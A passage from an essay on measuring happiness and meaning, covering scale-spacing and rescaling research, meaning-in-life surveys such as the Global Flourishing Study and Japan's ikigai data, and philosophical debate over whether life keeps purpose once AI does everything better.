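One way to test the scale is to check whether people's answers predict what they do later. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, compared people's scores with their later "get-me-out-of-here actions". In several countries and several areas of life, people with lower scores were more likely to leave. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe the relationship as nearly a straight line for satisfaction with jobs, housing and health. So a drop from 8 to 7 raises the chance of leaving about as much as a drop from 4 to 3, which suggests that the steps on the scale are of similar size. This inference assumes that the chance of leaving rises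 evenly with unhappiness, which nobody has measured. But if the steps were very unequal, the chance of leaving would have to rise unevenly in exactly the way that hid this, and it would be a strange coincidence if that happened in several areas of life.

Kaiser and Lepinteur asked some 1,100 Americans and Britons to drag the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line until the gaps matched how they had used the numbers when rating their lives. They then measured how uneven each person's gaps were by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value. This measure runs from 0, when all the gaps are equal, to 1, when a single gap takes up the whole line. Their preferred estimate of the average was 0.17. The scores 0, 1 and 3 in the three-answer example have an unevenness of 0.33, about twice that. Around 36 per cent of people said they had meant the gaps to be exactly equal.

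People asked to place the numbers 0 to 10 on a line may space them evenly just because they are numbers, even if they used the scale unevenly when rating their lives. To check, Kaiser and Lepinteur had people rate their height and weight from 0 to 10 and then state them in ordinary units. The unevenness was about 0.14 for height and between 0.17 and 0.24 for weight. This is reassuring if people rate their satisfaction roughly as they rate their height.

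They then recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. About 60 per cent of the estimates would switch between positive and negative under some spacing of the scale's steps. With an unevenness of no more than 0.20, the share fell to about 25 per cent, and most of these were already weak results. Plausible spacings reversed almost none of the statistically significant findings that the papers discussed.

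In the American example, the richer group comes out ahead whatever width we give each step. Richer people are less likely than poorer people to be on step 3 or below, and the same is true of every other step short of the top. Groups A and B don't meet this condition because A has fewer people at the bottom but also fewer at the top.

Bond and Lang are therefore right that the data alone cannot rank groups, but their objection only slightly weakens the claim that richer Americans rate their lives more highly. It weakens claims about the size of effects more. With an unevenness of 0.20, the sum that would make up for unemployment, estimated at $226,000, could be anything from $186,000 to $312,000. The logarithm is also in doubt, because unequal steps would distort estimates of how quickly the benefits of income diminish, as Andrew Oswald pointed out in 2008. If the upper steps are wider than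 the lower ones, rich people gain more from extra money than the equation implies, and the predictions for very high growth are too low.

(One further defence concerns cause and effect. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) shows that ordinary regressions can tell us about the average effect of something on happiness, even where they cannot rank groups by how happy they are.)

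### Adaptation and rescaling

For forecasts about AI, steps that change over time are a bigger problem than unequal steps. Suppose the bookkeeper answers 7 in 2026 and 7 again in 2040, after a new drug has cured her arthritis and her income has doubled. She may have got used to painless hands and feel no better than in 2026, which psychologists call adaptation, or the hedonic treadmill. Or she may feel much better but have learned how good a life can now be, so she gives a 7 to what she would once have called a 9. This change in what her number means is called rescaling.

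Prati and Senik write the difference as follows:

adaptation: score = f(h(c, a))

rescaling: score = f(h(c), a)

Here c is a person's circumstances, a is her aspirations, h is how satisfied she is, and f is the way she turns that satisfaction into a number. Under adaptation, rising aspirations lower her satisfaction. Under rescaling, her satisfaction depends only on her circumstances, and her aspirations affect only the number she reports. Either can keep reported satisfaction flat while circumstances improve. If adaptation explains the flat American series, half a century of growth did little for how people felt, and AI may do little too. If rescaling explains it, people became much more satisfied but their survey answers didn't show it.

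The ladder is especially open to rescaling because its top step is "the best possible life for you". Suppose that AI raises the best possible life from 10 to 15, measured on the 2026 scale, while the worst stays at 0. Someone whose life improves by half, from 7 to 10.5, will still answer 7, and someone whose life has not changed will go from 7 to 4.7. A flat world average in 2040 might then mean that most people's lives had improved about as fast as the best possible life had. The bookkeeper might even give a lower answer after reading that other people will live to 150, without feeling any worse than the day before.

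The cash trial gives some evidence of adaptation, since the early benefits disappeared while the money was still arriving. But people do not get used to everything. Prati and Senik point out that in the best-known example, a 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues, people paralysed in accidents rated themselves as significantly less happy than other people did, though less unhappy than one might have guessed. Many later writers misread the study as showing that the victims soon recovered their happiness.

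The best case for rescaling comes from a lottery that New Zealand holds each year to decide which of a group of applicants may immigrate. Because the draw is random, the winners and losers should be alike to begin with. Stillman and colleagues (2015) found that the winners' real incomes rose substantially, and that they placed themselves higher than they had been before they moved. Yet they reported no higher wellbeing than the losers. The researchers attributed this to rescaling, since the migrants now lived among people whose lives gave them a different idea of what was possible. But adaptation could also explain the result, if the migrants' hopes rose with their incomes and left them no more satisfied.

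### Memories of past scores

Prati and Senik try to measure rescaling, a change in how people use the scale, by asking people about the past. In 1959 Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964 a new sample gave an average rating of 6.81 and recalled having been at 5.92 five years earlier. People in 1964 therefore thought their lives had improved by 0.89 points, while the average rating had risen by only 0.23. If their memories were accurate, a life rated 6.58 in 1959 would have been rated 5.92 by the standards of 1964.

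To estimate the error in people's memories, Prati and Senik had 1,647 Americans place themselves on the ladder in January 2024 and asked them two weeks later where they had stood. The recalled scores were 0.12 too low on average, which they treat as memory error because people's standards can hardly change in two weeks. Subtracting this error leaves a change in standards of about 0.54 of a step between 1959 and 1964. Prati and Senik repeat the calculation for each five-year period up to 2008 and add the changes together. The Easterlin paradox disappears under either of two assumptions about how the ladder changed. If the whole ladder moved upwards, Americans' satisfaction roughly doubled over the half-century. If the bottom stayed fixed and the top moved, it rose about two and a half times, to 17.2 on the 1959 ladder.

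They say that no study has separated rescaling from adaptation and that both probably happen, so they do not claim to have shown that rescaling is the true explanation. Their series shows what follows if rescaling accounts for the whole gap between recalled and original scores, apart from a constant memory error. Easterlin explained the low recalled scores differently. He thought that people who are asked how satisfied they used to be remember, say, having a smaller house and judge how they would feel about it today, instead of remembering how they felt then. This would push recalled scores down even if people in 1959 had been just as satisfied as people were in 1964.

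The two-week test cannot rule this out, because this kind of error would appear only over years, as people's circumstances changed. It would then enter the calculation again in each period. Prati and Senik tested whether people's errors grow with time by asking them to recall their incomes, and found errors of about the same size after one year and after two. But people can remember what they earned without remembering how they felt. A more helpful check was to assume an error of 0.6, five times their estimate, and reconstructed satisfaction still rose. The direction of their result is therefore more reliable than its size, and I would put little weight on the figure of 17.2.

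Their method gives more believable results for disasters. In Germany, average life satisfaction rose by about 0.2 in 2020, during the pandemic. In Ukraine, it was the same in 2023, after the Russian invasion, as in 2018. Using recalled scores, Prati and Senik find that the invasion made Ukrainians substantially less satisfied. People who thought their lives had become worse gave similar numbers to before because their idea of a good life had become more modest. Emigration may also explain some of the stability, since the millions of people who left Ukraine may have differed from those who stayed. Even so, it is easier to believe that people used the scale differently than that the war made no difference to how their lives were going.

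### Evidence that could separate them

Researchers could hold part of the question fixed with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people that respondents rate on the same scale. So far, researchers have mainly used them to compare how different people use a scale at one time, but surveys could repeat the same descriptions year after year. If people rated a vignette 7 in 2026 and 5 in 2040, their standards would have risen.

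A vignette would be more useful if it described feelings rather than circumstances. Suppose it describes a woman with a small flat, a steady job and a bad knee. Someone in 2040 may give her a low score because he would hate to live like that, which we would also expect from adaptation. Now suppose it says that she wakes up looking forward to the day, laughs often and rarely worries. Higher aspirations among respondents do not make her any less cheerful, so a lower score for her would be a sign of rescaling.

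Recalled scores will also become more informative, because Gallup restored the question about the past to its World Poll in 2023, after dropping it in 2009. If ladder scores are still near 5.5 in the 2030s but people say they used to be much lower, adaptation and rescaling will both remain possible explanations. If people say they used to be in about the same place, there will be little reason to suspect a large hidden improvement.

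Researchers can avoid relying on memory by asking people at random moments of the day how they feel, as Killingsworth's app did. The question doesn't mention a "best possible life", so news of other people's long lives should affect the answer less. If people in 2040 were calmer and in less pain from hour to hour than people are now, but the ladder had not moved, that would suggest the ladder had failed to measure an improvement. If neither had changed, adaptation would be more likely, or AI might have done little for them. However, people can change what they mean by "very calm", and this test would miss the large benefit of a longer life if its days were no more pleasant. Questions that ask for a count, such as how many nights last week someone lay awake worrying, leave less room for changing standards.

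People's behavior could serve as a further check. Kaiser and Oswald's method links people's scores to the chance that they will leave a job or a home. If people who answer 7 in 2040 are much less inclined to leave than people who answer 7 now, a 7 will probably mean a better life then than it does today. This check would work best for homes, since many people may not have jobs by then.

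## Meaning and purpose: what the words cover and what surveys find

Happiness concerns how a life feels, or how satisfied someone is with it, while meaning concerns whether the life, or something in it, matters. Even a happiness score that meant the same in 2040 as in 2026 would therefore leave meaning out. The bookkeeper has no doubt that her days are pleasant, but she hesitated over the question of whether the things she does are worthwhile. Happiness and meaning often go together, but a person can have one without the other. A father who spends a year beside a sick child's hospital bed may be miserable for most of it and never doubt that he is doing something important.

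Purpose is narrower than meaning. It is an aim that organises what a person does, such as finishing a degree. A man bent on ruining a former business partner has a strong purpose, though many people would say that it gives his life little meaning. A retired midwife with no great aims left may still find meaning in the children she delivered. Surveys often don't distinguish between the two, so it can be unclear which one a respondent had in mind.

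### Sisyphus and the engineer

Philosophers disagree about whether meaning depends on how a person feels about her life, on what the life contains, or on both. They often test these views on the story of Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a stone up a hill for ever, and it rolled back down each time. In *Good and Evil* (1970), the philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and gave him an overwhelming desire to roll stones. He would achieve no more than before, but he would spend eternity doing what he wanted. Taylor concluded that this would give his life meaning, because meaning comes from within a person. Taylor also imagined a version in which the stones stayed at the top and Sisyphus built a beautiful temple from them, and suspected that Sisyphus would be bored once he had finished it.

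Taylor's subjective account explains why the same job can be meaningful to one person and meaningless to another, and it doesn't require anyone to judge other people's pursuits. But it implies that the gods could make any life meaningful by altering the person living it, which many readers find hard to accept.

Marinescu comes close to Taylor's view in her comments on Stevenson. She discusses Hirayama, a man who cleans public toilets in Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, and argues that his attitude makes his life meaningful, whatever the work. She compares him with Albert Camus's Sisyphus, who finds contentment by embracing his absurd task. But her example seems to me to suggest that the work matters too. Part of the attitude she admires is a sense of service to others, and Hirayama, unlike Sisyphus, does serve others, since people use the toilets he cleans.

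On an objective account, a life has meaning because of what is in it. Thaddeus Metz, in *Meaning in Life* (2013), ties meaning to using one's reason well in pursuit of, roughly, the good, the true and the beautiful. Enjoying the pursuit may add to its meaning but isn't required. By this standard, rolling a stone would not give Sisyphus's life meaning, even if he loved doing it.

An engineer who keeps a city's drinking water clean might prevent thousands of cases of cholera, yet find the work tedious and think mostly about the weekend. Her work gives her life a good deal of meaning on an objective account like Metz's, but very little on Taylor's.

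Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) gives a hybrid account that she calls "fitting fulfilment". A person's life has meaning when she loves something worth loving and engages with it in a positive way. Sisyphus loves something worthless, and the engineer does something worthwhile without loving it, so both of their lives lack meaning.

| | Contented Sisyphus | Unmoved engineer |
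|---|---|---|
| Taylor (subjective) | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
| Metz (objective) | Not meaningful | Meaningful |
| Wolf (hybrid) | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
| Likely answer in a survey | High | Low |

Wolf's verdict on the engineer is the harder one to accept, because the engineer's work keeps thousands of people healthy. Wolf could reply that the work has great value for the city but doesn't make the engineer's own life meaningful, which is a reasonable distinction if the subject is the engineer's wellbeing. Wolf's verdict on Sisyphus requires a standard for what is worth loving, and she admits that she doesn't have a full theory of it.

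The last row of the table matters most for measurement. A survey agrees with Taylor in both cases, whichever philosopher is right.

### How surveys ask about meaning

Gallup has asked people around the world a yes-or-no question: "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" Psychologists generally prefer longer surveys. The best known is the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which Michael Steger and three colleagues published in 2006. Respondents rate ten statements from 1 ("absolutely untrue") to 7 ("absolutely true"). Five statements concern the presence of meaning, such as having a clear sense of purpose, and five concern the search for it. Because the two sets are scored separately, they can distinguish the bookkeeper, who has no purpose and has stopped looking for one, from her neighbour, who tries a new course or charity every month. Both might answer "no" to Gallup's question.

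The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's flourishing questionnaire covers meaning and five other domains of life. It has two questions on each domain, and people answer each one on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Domain | What the two questions cover |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life as a whole; how happy the person usually feels |
| Health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | Whether her activities are worthwhile; whether she understands her purpose in life |
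| Character | Whether she always tries to do good; whether she can put off happiness for the sake of more later |
| Relationships | Whether she is content with them; whether they are as satisfying as she would want |
| Financial security | How often she worries about living expenses; how often she worries about safety, food or housing |

In *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings*, Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele (2019) tested the questionnaire on 8,873 people in the United States, China, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Mexico. VanderWeele and Teubner regard the first five domains as ends in themselves and financial security as a means to them, so researchers often report the average both with and without the financial questions.

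The average can hide a lack of meaning. Suppose the bookkeeper gives 9 for both happiness questions, 8 for both on health, 4 and 3 for meaning, 6 for both on character, 8 for both on relationships and 10 for both on finances. Her average is 7.4, so by this measure she is flourishing slightly more than the average American, at 7.1. Anyone who wants to know about meaning has to look at the two meaning questions separately.

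None of the twelve questions covers autonomy, knowledge or achievement. VanderWeele and Teubner acknowledge that the six domains are not exhaustive. They list rival models that include others, such as Carol Ryff's, which has autonomy and personal growth, and Martin Seligman's, which has achievement.

### Meaning in rich and poor countries

Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) compared answers to Gallup's yes-or-no question from 132 nations. Life satisfaction was much higher in wealthy nations, but a larger share of people in poor nations said their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion explained much of this difference. Stevenson reports that the negative relationship between income and meaning disappeared once Oishi and Diener accounted for how religious each nation was.

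An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in every country 95 per cent of religious people and 80 per cent of other people answer "yes". In a poor country where 90 per cent of people are religious, 93.5 per cent of the population will answer "yes". In a rich country where 30 per cent are religious, 84.5 per cent will. The poor country leads by nine points only because more of its people are religious.

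If countries become less religious because they become richer, then wealth still reduces meaning, by weakening religion. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a synthesis of earlier research, offers an explanation of this kind, in which people turn to religion to cope with misery and religion is therefore more common where life is hard. If so, abundance from AI might weaken religion, and with it some people's sense of meaning, in places that are still poor and devout. The loss would be much smaller in Sweden, where few people are devout now. But if religion has declined for reasons unrelated to income, we can infer little from the cross-country pattern about what more income would do.

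The same synthesis reports a correlation of −0.33 between a nation's average sense of meaning and its average life satisfaction. Individuals who find more meaning in their lives, however, tend to be more satisfied with them. Two measures can correlate negatively across national averages even when they correlate positively among individuals, so the national figures give no reason to think that a person must choose between a satisfying life and a meaningful one.

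The decline with wealth is also specific to some questions. Stevenson found little relationship between average income and other eudaimonic measures from Gallup, such as whether people felt proud of something they did yesterday, did something interesting, or were bored. People in rich countries may therefore be less likely to think their lives as a whole have a purpose, but find their days about as interesting as people elsewhere do. Religion could explain this difference too, since it offers a purpose for a whole life but has less to do with whether a particular day is interesting.

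Stevenson concludes that income alone does very little for meaning, and that pursuing it could do harm if it leaves people less time for volunteering, friends or church. Her data can't be used to test the second claim, because they compare countries rather than follow people as they become richer. If that claim is right, an AI boom could do good as well as harm, since someone who gets more income without working longer for it would have more time for all three.

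### What goes with ikigai in Japan

The Japanese government has collected data on *ikigai* since 2024. Ikigai is an everyday word for what makes life worth living, and people apply it to children, hobbies, faith and friendships as readily as to jobs. The official survey asks people how much ikigai they feel, from 0 (none at all) to 10 (the fullest). Stevenson describes the results, which Hironobu Ueda and two colleagues at the Cabinet Office's research institute analysed in 2025.

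People with higher incomes reported somewhat more ikigai, but the relationship was much weaker than the one between income and life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in community life were much more strongly linked to ikigai than income was, and people with low ikigai were far more likely to do little or none of either. Ikigai was linked more closely to people's relationships, while life satisfaction was linked more closely to their financial and material circumstances.

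The positive link between income and meaning within a country makes it harder to believe that money itself makes life less meaningful. This link is consistent with Oishi and Diener's findings, because comparisons within one country hold much of its religion and culture constant.

The survey finding about volunteering can't establish that people in a world without jobs would find meaning in clubs and charities instead. People who already feel that life is worth living may be more willing to volunteer, and poor health could both keep someone from volunteering and make life feel less worthwhile. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people over time or invite a random selection of them to volunteer.

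### The Global Flourishing Study

A much larger project does follow the same people over time, with surveys planned every year for five years. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents results from the first round, in which Gallup surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries, mostly in 2023. Samples ranged from 1,473 in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States, and Gallup weighted each to resemble the country's adult population.

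Without the financial questions, average flourishing was highest in Indonesia (8.47), Mexico (8.19) and the Philippines (8.11), and lowest in the United Kingdom (6.88), Turkey (6.59) and Japan (5.93). The order for meaning was similar in *Mapping Demographic Variations in Purpose and Meaning Across the World*, a preprint that uses the same data. Indonesia came first, Mexico second and the Philippines fourth, followed by Egypt, Argentina, Nigeria, Kenya and Brazil. Germany was sixteenth, the United States seventeenth, Sweden nineteenth, the United Kingdom twentieth and Japan last. Within countries, older people tended to report more meaning, as did people who were married, were highly educated or regularly attended religious services.

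VanderWeele and colleagues call the negative relationship between meaning and national income "particularly striking". They do not claim that growth lowers meaning, but they suggest that the decline of religion in richer countries may explain much of the pattern. (Several Templeton foundations, which have long supported research on religion, helped to pay for the study. The data are public, so a sceptic can check the analysis.)

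In the study, childhood hardship had no consistent relationship with meaning in adulthood. Americans and Argentines who remembered a childhood short of money reported more meaning, and Poles who remembered a comfortable one reported less. But in nearly every country, people who had been abused or felt like outsiders as children reported less. The findings give little support to the idea that people need to suffer to find life meaningful, though a little struggle may help in some places. These results rely on adults' memories of when they were about twelve.

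### Whether the country comparison is sound

The contrast between rich countries with more satisfaction and poor countries with more meaning depends partly on how satisfaction is measured. In the same 22 countries, *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* found that income per person had a correlation of 0.58 with the average score on the Cantril ladder, but only 0.05 with life satisfaction and −0.08 with happiness. Sweden ranked second on the ladder but in the middle for satisfaction and happiness. Indonesia ranked first for both and fifth on the ladder.

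The ladder may therefore be the exception. Its mention of the best possible life may lead people to think of money and security, and it is also Gallup's usual measure in the international comparisons that link income with satisfaction. If so, the contrast is between the ladder and most other questions about wellbeing, not between happiness and meaning. With only 22 countries, the estimates are rough, and the true correlation for life satisfaction could plausibly be anywhere from −0.38 to 0.46.

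The way Gallup reached people may also have affected the results. It relied more on telephone interviews in poorer countries, where the internet is less reliable, and more on web forms in richer ones. People tend to describe their lives more favourably to an interviewer than on a web form. This would raise scores for meaning in poorer countries and hide a positive link between income and life satisfaction. The economist David Blanchflower raised this problem in a 2026 critique of the study. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study*, agree that it probably affects the results but say the size of the effect is hard to estimate, because Gallup did not assign people to telephone or web at random. They point out that each participant answers by the same method every year, so the problem matters less for tracking changes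 within a country.

Blanchflower also doubts that so many questions are necessary, since most of them may reflect a single underlying level of wellbeing. VanderWeele and colleagues reply that scores on the ladder question rise with national income, while scores for meaning fall. This is a good answer if the difference is real. The way Gallup reached people can't fully explain the difference, because participants answered both questions in the same interview.

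Translation is a further difficulty, because the word chosen for "purpose" can suggest a career in one language and a divine calling in another. Padgett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*, describe how Gallup had translators review and pretest each version, and scholars in several countries confirmed the wording. Interviews during development still suggested that people in different countries understood some questions differently. Padgett and colleagues therefore analyse each country separately and treat the versions as closely related rather than identical questions. VanderWeele and colleagues also warn against reading the list of national averages as a ranking.

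That caution is hard to reconcile with their emphasis on national income and meaning, which depends on comparing the same averages. Translation errors unrelated to wealth would make a pattern harder to see but wouldn't create one. Errors that vary with wealth are a bigger problem because they could create a false pattern. For example, people in poorer countries may be more willing to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out. "I understand my purpose in life" is a statement of this kind, but the question about worthwhile activities is not, so it would be useful to check whether scores on both decline with income to the same degree.

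Japan's low scores have prompted a similar suspicion, because Japanese respondents often choose numbers near the middle of a scale. VanderWeele and colleagues reply that Japan also scores low on questions with only two options and so no middle. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but modesty could still make someone reluctant to claim an important purpose in any format. The official ikigai question uses a concept that Japanese people already have, whereas VanderWeele and colleagues concede that Western perspectives shaped their own questions. They would like to add some that suit each culture.

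Oishi and Diener's yes-or-no question avoids the problem of the middle of the scale but loses a lot of information. If people answer "yes" whenever their sense of meaning is above 4 out of 10, everyone answers "yes" in a country where everyone is at 5. In a country where 85 per cent of people are at 9 and the rest are at 2, only 85 per cent answer "yes", although the average is almost 8. A finer scale would rank the second country higher. The Global Flourishing Study, which used scales from 0 to 10, nevertheless found the same broad pattern as the yes-or-no question. This agreement is better evidence than either result alone because the two formats have different weaknesses, though a tendency to give agreeable answers could affect both.

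Later rounds of the study will be more useful for learning what causes meaning to change, if enough people stay in it. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of participants took part in the second round, with 84 per cent in the United States but only 32 per cent in Brazil and 24 per cent in Hong Kong. If people who lose their sense of purpose also stop answering surveys, the remaining participants will have a stronger sense of purpose, on average, than the country as a whole.

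### What an answer can establish

With better translations and finer scales, researchers could measure more accurately how meaningful people feel their lives are. How much this shows about whether those lives are meaningful depends on the philosophical account. If Taylor is right, an honest answer is nearly conclusive, apart from passing moods and misunderstandings. On Wolf's account, an honest low answer is strong evidence that a person's life lacks meaning, because she isn't fulfilled, but a high answer shows only that she is fulfilled, which is one of the two things meaning requires. On an objective account, people can overrate or underrate the meaning in their lives, as Sisyphus and the engineer do.

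Religious belief illustrates the difference. Suppose a woman in a poor country answers 10 because she believes that God has a plan for her. Taylor would count her life as meaningful whether or not her belief is true. An objectivist may want to know whether the plan exists, which can't be learned from a survey. Or the objectivist may point out that her belief leads her to feed and visit her neighbours, which is valuable even if the belief is false.

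Still, people are often good judges of whether they matter. A volunteer at a food bank sees who eats, and a grandmother knows whether her grandchildren come to her when they are upset. Their feeling that they matter depends on evidence, unlike the feeling the gods gave Sisyphus. An assistant that praised the bookkeeper's puzzles every evening might raise her answer without making the puzzles matter more.

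Researchers can partly check people's answers against what they do for others. The ikigai results are encouraging, since people who volunteered more also found life more worth living. But the Global Flourishing Study found a pattern closer to the engineer's case. Adults who had suffered abuse or felt like outsiders as children were more likely than others to volunteer, give to charity and help strangers, yet as a group they reported less meaning. They rank near the bottom on a measure based on feeling, but would rank well above that on one based on what they contribute to other people's lives.

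## Whether life can have purpose when machines do everything better

Those adults could help strangers because there were strangers who needed help. In Bostrom's post-instrumental world, nobody needs a human volunteer. The food bank has closed because nobody is hungry, and if someone fancies a meal, a machine cooks a better one. Many people fear that life in such a world would have no purpose. This worry, the purpose problem, amounts to a short argument:

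1. A person has purpose only if something she does makes a difference.
2. In a post-instrumental world, nothing that any human does makes a difference.
3. So in a post-instrumental world, nobody has purpose.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises. Someone could also accept the conclusion but deny that the loss would be very bad.

People could still have aims if machines did everything better, so "purpose" has to mean more here than an aim that organises what a person does. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes it as something worthwhile that takes sustained effort and draws on a person's different abilities. Machines threaten purpose by providing shortcuts. The bookkeeper could spend a year redecorating her flat, but it is hard to see why she should if machines could give her a nicer one within hours.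 Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Needs such as paying rent and brushing teeth give people's days a structure, and no human being has yet lived without them.

### Whether purpose has to make a difference

"Making a difference" can mean causing a good result, or causing one that would not have happened otherwise. Suppose a surgeon on night duty saves a patient, but an equally good colleague was on call and would have saved him too. Few people would call the surgeon's work that night pointless. If causing a good result is enough for purpose, the second premise is false, because the bookkeeper can still bake a loaf that her neighbour eats. If purpose requires a good result that would not have happened otherwise, the second premise is more plausible, but the surgeon is a counterexample to the first premise.

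This weakens the argument but does not refute it. Baking the loaf is optional in a way that operating on the patient was not. In a post-instrumental world, a human surgeon would also operate less well than the machine, so the patient would be taking a risk just to give the surgeon something to do. The reply works best for activities like baking, where doing the work less well than a machine harms nobody.

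In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2026) asks what people would lose if machines did all the work. He grew up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. But machines may soon reach every new idea before people do, just as another expedition reached the South Pole before Robert Falcon Scott. Lederman now thinks that being first doesn't matter. If an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because he still relieved an enormous amount of suffering. This is a good answer to someone who wants to be first, but it helps less with the purpose problem, because Fleming still helped patients whom the alien had never treated.

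Lederman thinks that service, or meeting other people's significant needs, is good in itself. He accepts that full automation would end it, but denies that life would be worse overall. He argues that most work is bad, and mentions Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan whose 2021 post praising "lying flat" appealed to many overworked young Chinese. He also finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it takes away someone's chance to be a hero. That is a convincing reason not to keep diseases going for the benefit of doctors, but the doctors could still lose something, just as some veterans never feel as useful again in peacetime even though their country is better off.

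The first premise also depends on what makes a life meaningful. It is false on Taylor's subjective account, because wanting to do something is enough. Metz's objective account supports it. According to Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom acknowledges that life in a deep utopia would lack one of Metz's main ingredients, being oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate the good things around them, and would have more of them to appreciate than we do. His own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", doesn't require a meaningful life to produce anything good. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but objects that Bostrom never systematically defends it against its rivals. Wolf's hybrid account falls in between. It requires active engagement with something worth loving, so someone who listens closely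 to Bach every day might qualify without adding anything to the music.

*The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics* (Blog of the APA, 2025) proposes sorting losses of meaning into kinds, or "meaningfulness gaps", instead of asking whether meaning as a whole survives. It warns against both treating every automated task as a catastrophe and assuming that efficiency or enjoyment always outweighs meaning. *All Play and No Work?* (2025) is more pessimistic and focuses mainly on work with intrinsic value, such as scientific research, philosophy and art. If AI does this work more efficiently, people will have less incentive to do it and may lose the skills. The article argues that even for those who continue, the mere existence of the AI would undermine the meaning and value of their work, and that this gives us some reason to slow AI development.

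The argument about mere existence is stronger for research than for art. A mathematician wants to find out something nobody knows, and she fails if a machine has already proved the theorem. She may still come to understand it, which Lederman counts among the things that matter. But a man who writes a song about his dead brother isn't trying to write the best possible one, so a machine's better song takes little away from his.

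### Deep redundancy and Bostrom's defences

The second premise is plausible only under deep redundancy, because shallow redundancy, the loss of jobs, still leaves people with plenty of useful things to do. Learning is one of Bostrom's examples of deep redundancy, and Hammerton mentions a five-page handout in the book on whether AI could edit knowledge directly into a brain.

Suppose the bookkeeper wants to know Italian so that she can talk to her brother's wife. Once a machine can do this editing, she no longer has to study for that. Studying might also train her memory, and she might enjoy the lessons, but the machine can give her the better memory and the enjoyment too. A good enough machine could directly deliver any benefit that results from studying. Her only remaining reasons to study would involve the studying itself, such as wanting to have learned the language by her own effort.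 The same argument applies to exercise, but it applies less easily to bringing up a child, who may want his own mother and not a more skilful substitute.

Bostrom's first three defences point to other things that could make life good, without disputing the second premise. The first is pleasure, which he suspects might be the most important element. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress. The second is the texture of experience, meaning what the pleasure is about. People could take pleasure in beauty, in understanding something true, or in admiring goodness, as believers have imagined doing in heaven. Alexander's *Book Review* describes Bostrom's suggestion that people with enhanced minds could appreciate far more art than anyone can now. If they eventually ran out of profound works, they would still have humbler pleasures they could always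 repeat, like tea.

So far in Bostrom's account, people only receive experiences, so he adds activity for its own sake. Dancing is an example, because a dancer isn't trying to get anywhere.

His fourth defence, artificial purpose, gives an activity a goal. Golfers aim to get the ball into the hole with a club, so carrying it there by hand would not achieve their goal. Similarly, someone in utopia could decide to climb Everest without any help from AI, and a machine could not achieve that goal for her even though it could put her on the summit.

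Bostrom expects some people to find such goals fake because they invented the goals themselves. His last defence is that other people can supply more natural ones. If A cares about satisfying B's wishes, and B wants A to do something personally, A has a reason to do it that no machine can remove. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple asked their friend to speak and would be disappointed if he had put no thought into it. Traditions can work the same way, because a village would not keep its festival going by having robots perform it.

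Alexander finds one version of this defence gimmicky. One person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save. The sadness has no other purpose, and whoever arranged it could presumably cancel it. Alexander also doubts that religious ritual would keep its meaning in a world where everything is known. If superintelligent people could work out which religion was true, going to church might become like doing one's taxes.

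Ordinary relationships are much less contrived. A dying man who wants his daughter beside him doesn't want this just to give her something to do. Her visit makes a difference that a machine could not make, so the second premise is false as it stands. How much purpose this leaves depends on how much people still want each other rather than machines. Greenberg says a friend of his still prefers to discuss her problems with him, but some of her other friends would rather talk to an AI. Bostrom concedes that it is not obvious what people will choose. If the bookkeeper's friends all come to prefer their AI assistants, she will lose this source of purpose, whichever theory of meaning is right.

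Bostrom also expects "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape, to become more important once there are no emergencies. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but invisible until the sun goes down. The idea is hard to assess because, by his account, most of these values are still obscure to us.

Hammerton's complaint that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh one source of value against another applies mainly to pleasure and the texture of experience, which are meant to compensate for lost purpose, whereas personal ties would preserve some of the purpose itself. Hammerton also expects many readers to wonder why they should worry now about a world of brain editing. Bostrom answers that humanity may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and that extreme cases show what we value, as a particle accelerator shows what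 matter is made of. Hammerton finds this answer excellent, but complains that Bostrom never goes back to say what particular cases have taught us.

### Danaher's five threats and two utopias

The philosopher John Danaher begins with jobs, and he would be glad to see them go. He already asked what people would do without them in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016). In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, partly because of its hierarchies and the limits it puts on their freedom. But he also thinks that automating technologies threaten human flourishing in five ways, which Marinescu summarises:

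- Severance: people's activity no longer affects what happens in the world, so they have less sense of achievement.
- Lost agency: people have fewer chances to contribute something of value to others or to exercise their virtues.
- Attention: companies capture people's attention for profit and distract them from what matters to them.
- Opacity: the world becomes harder to understand.
- Autonomy: AI systems filter people's options and manipulate them.

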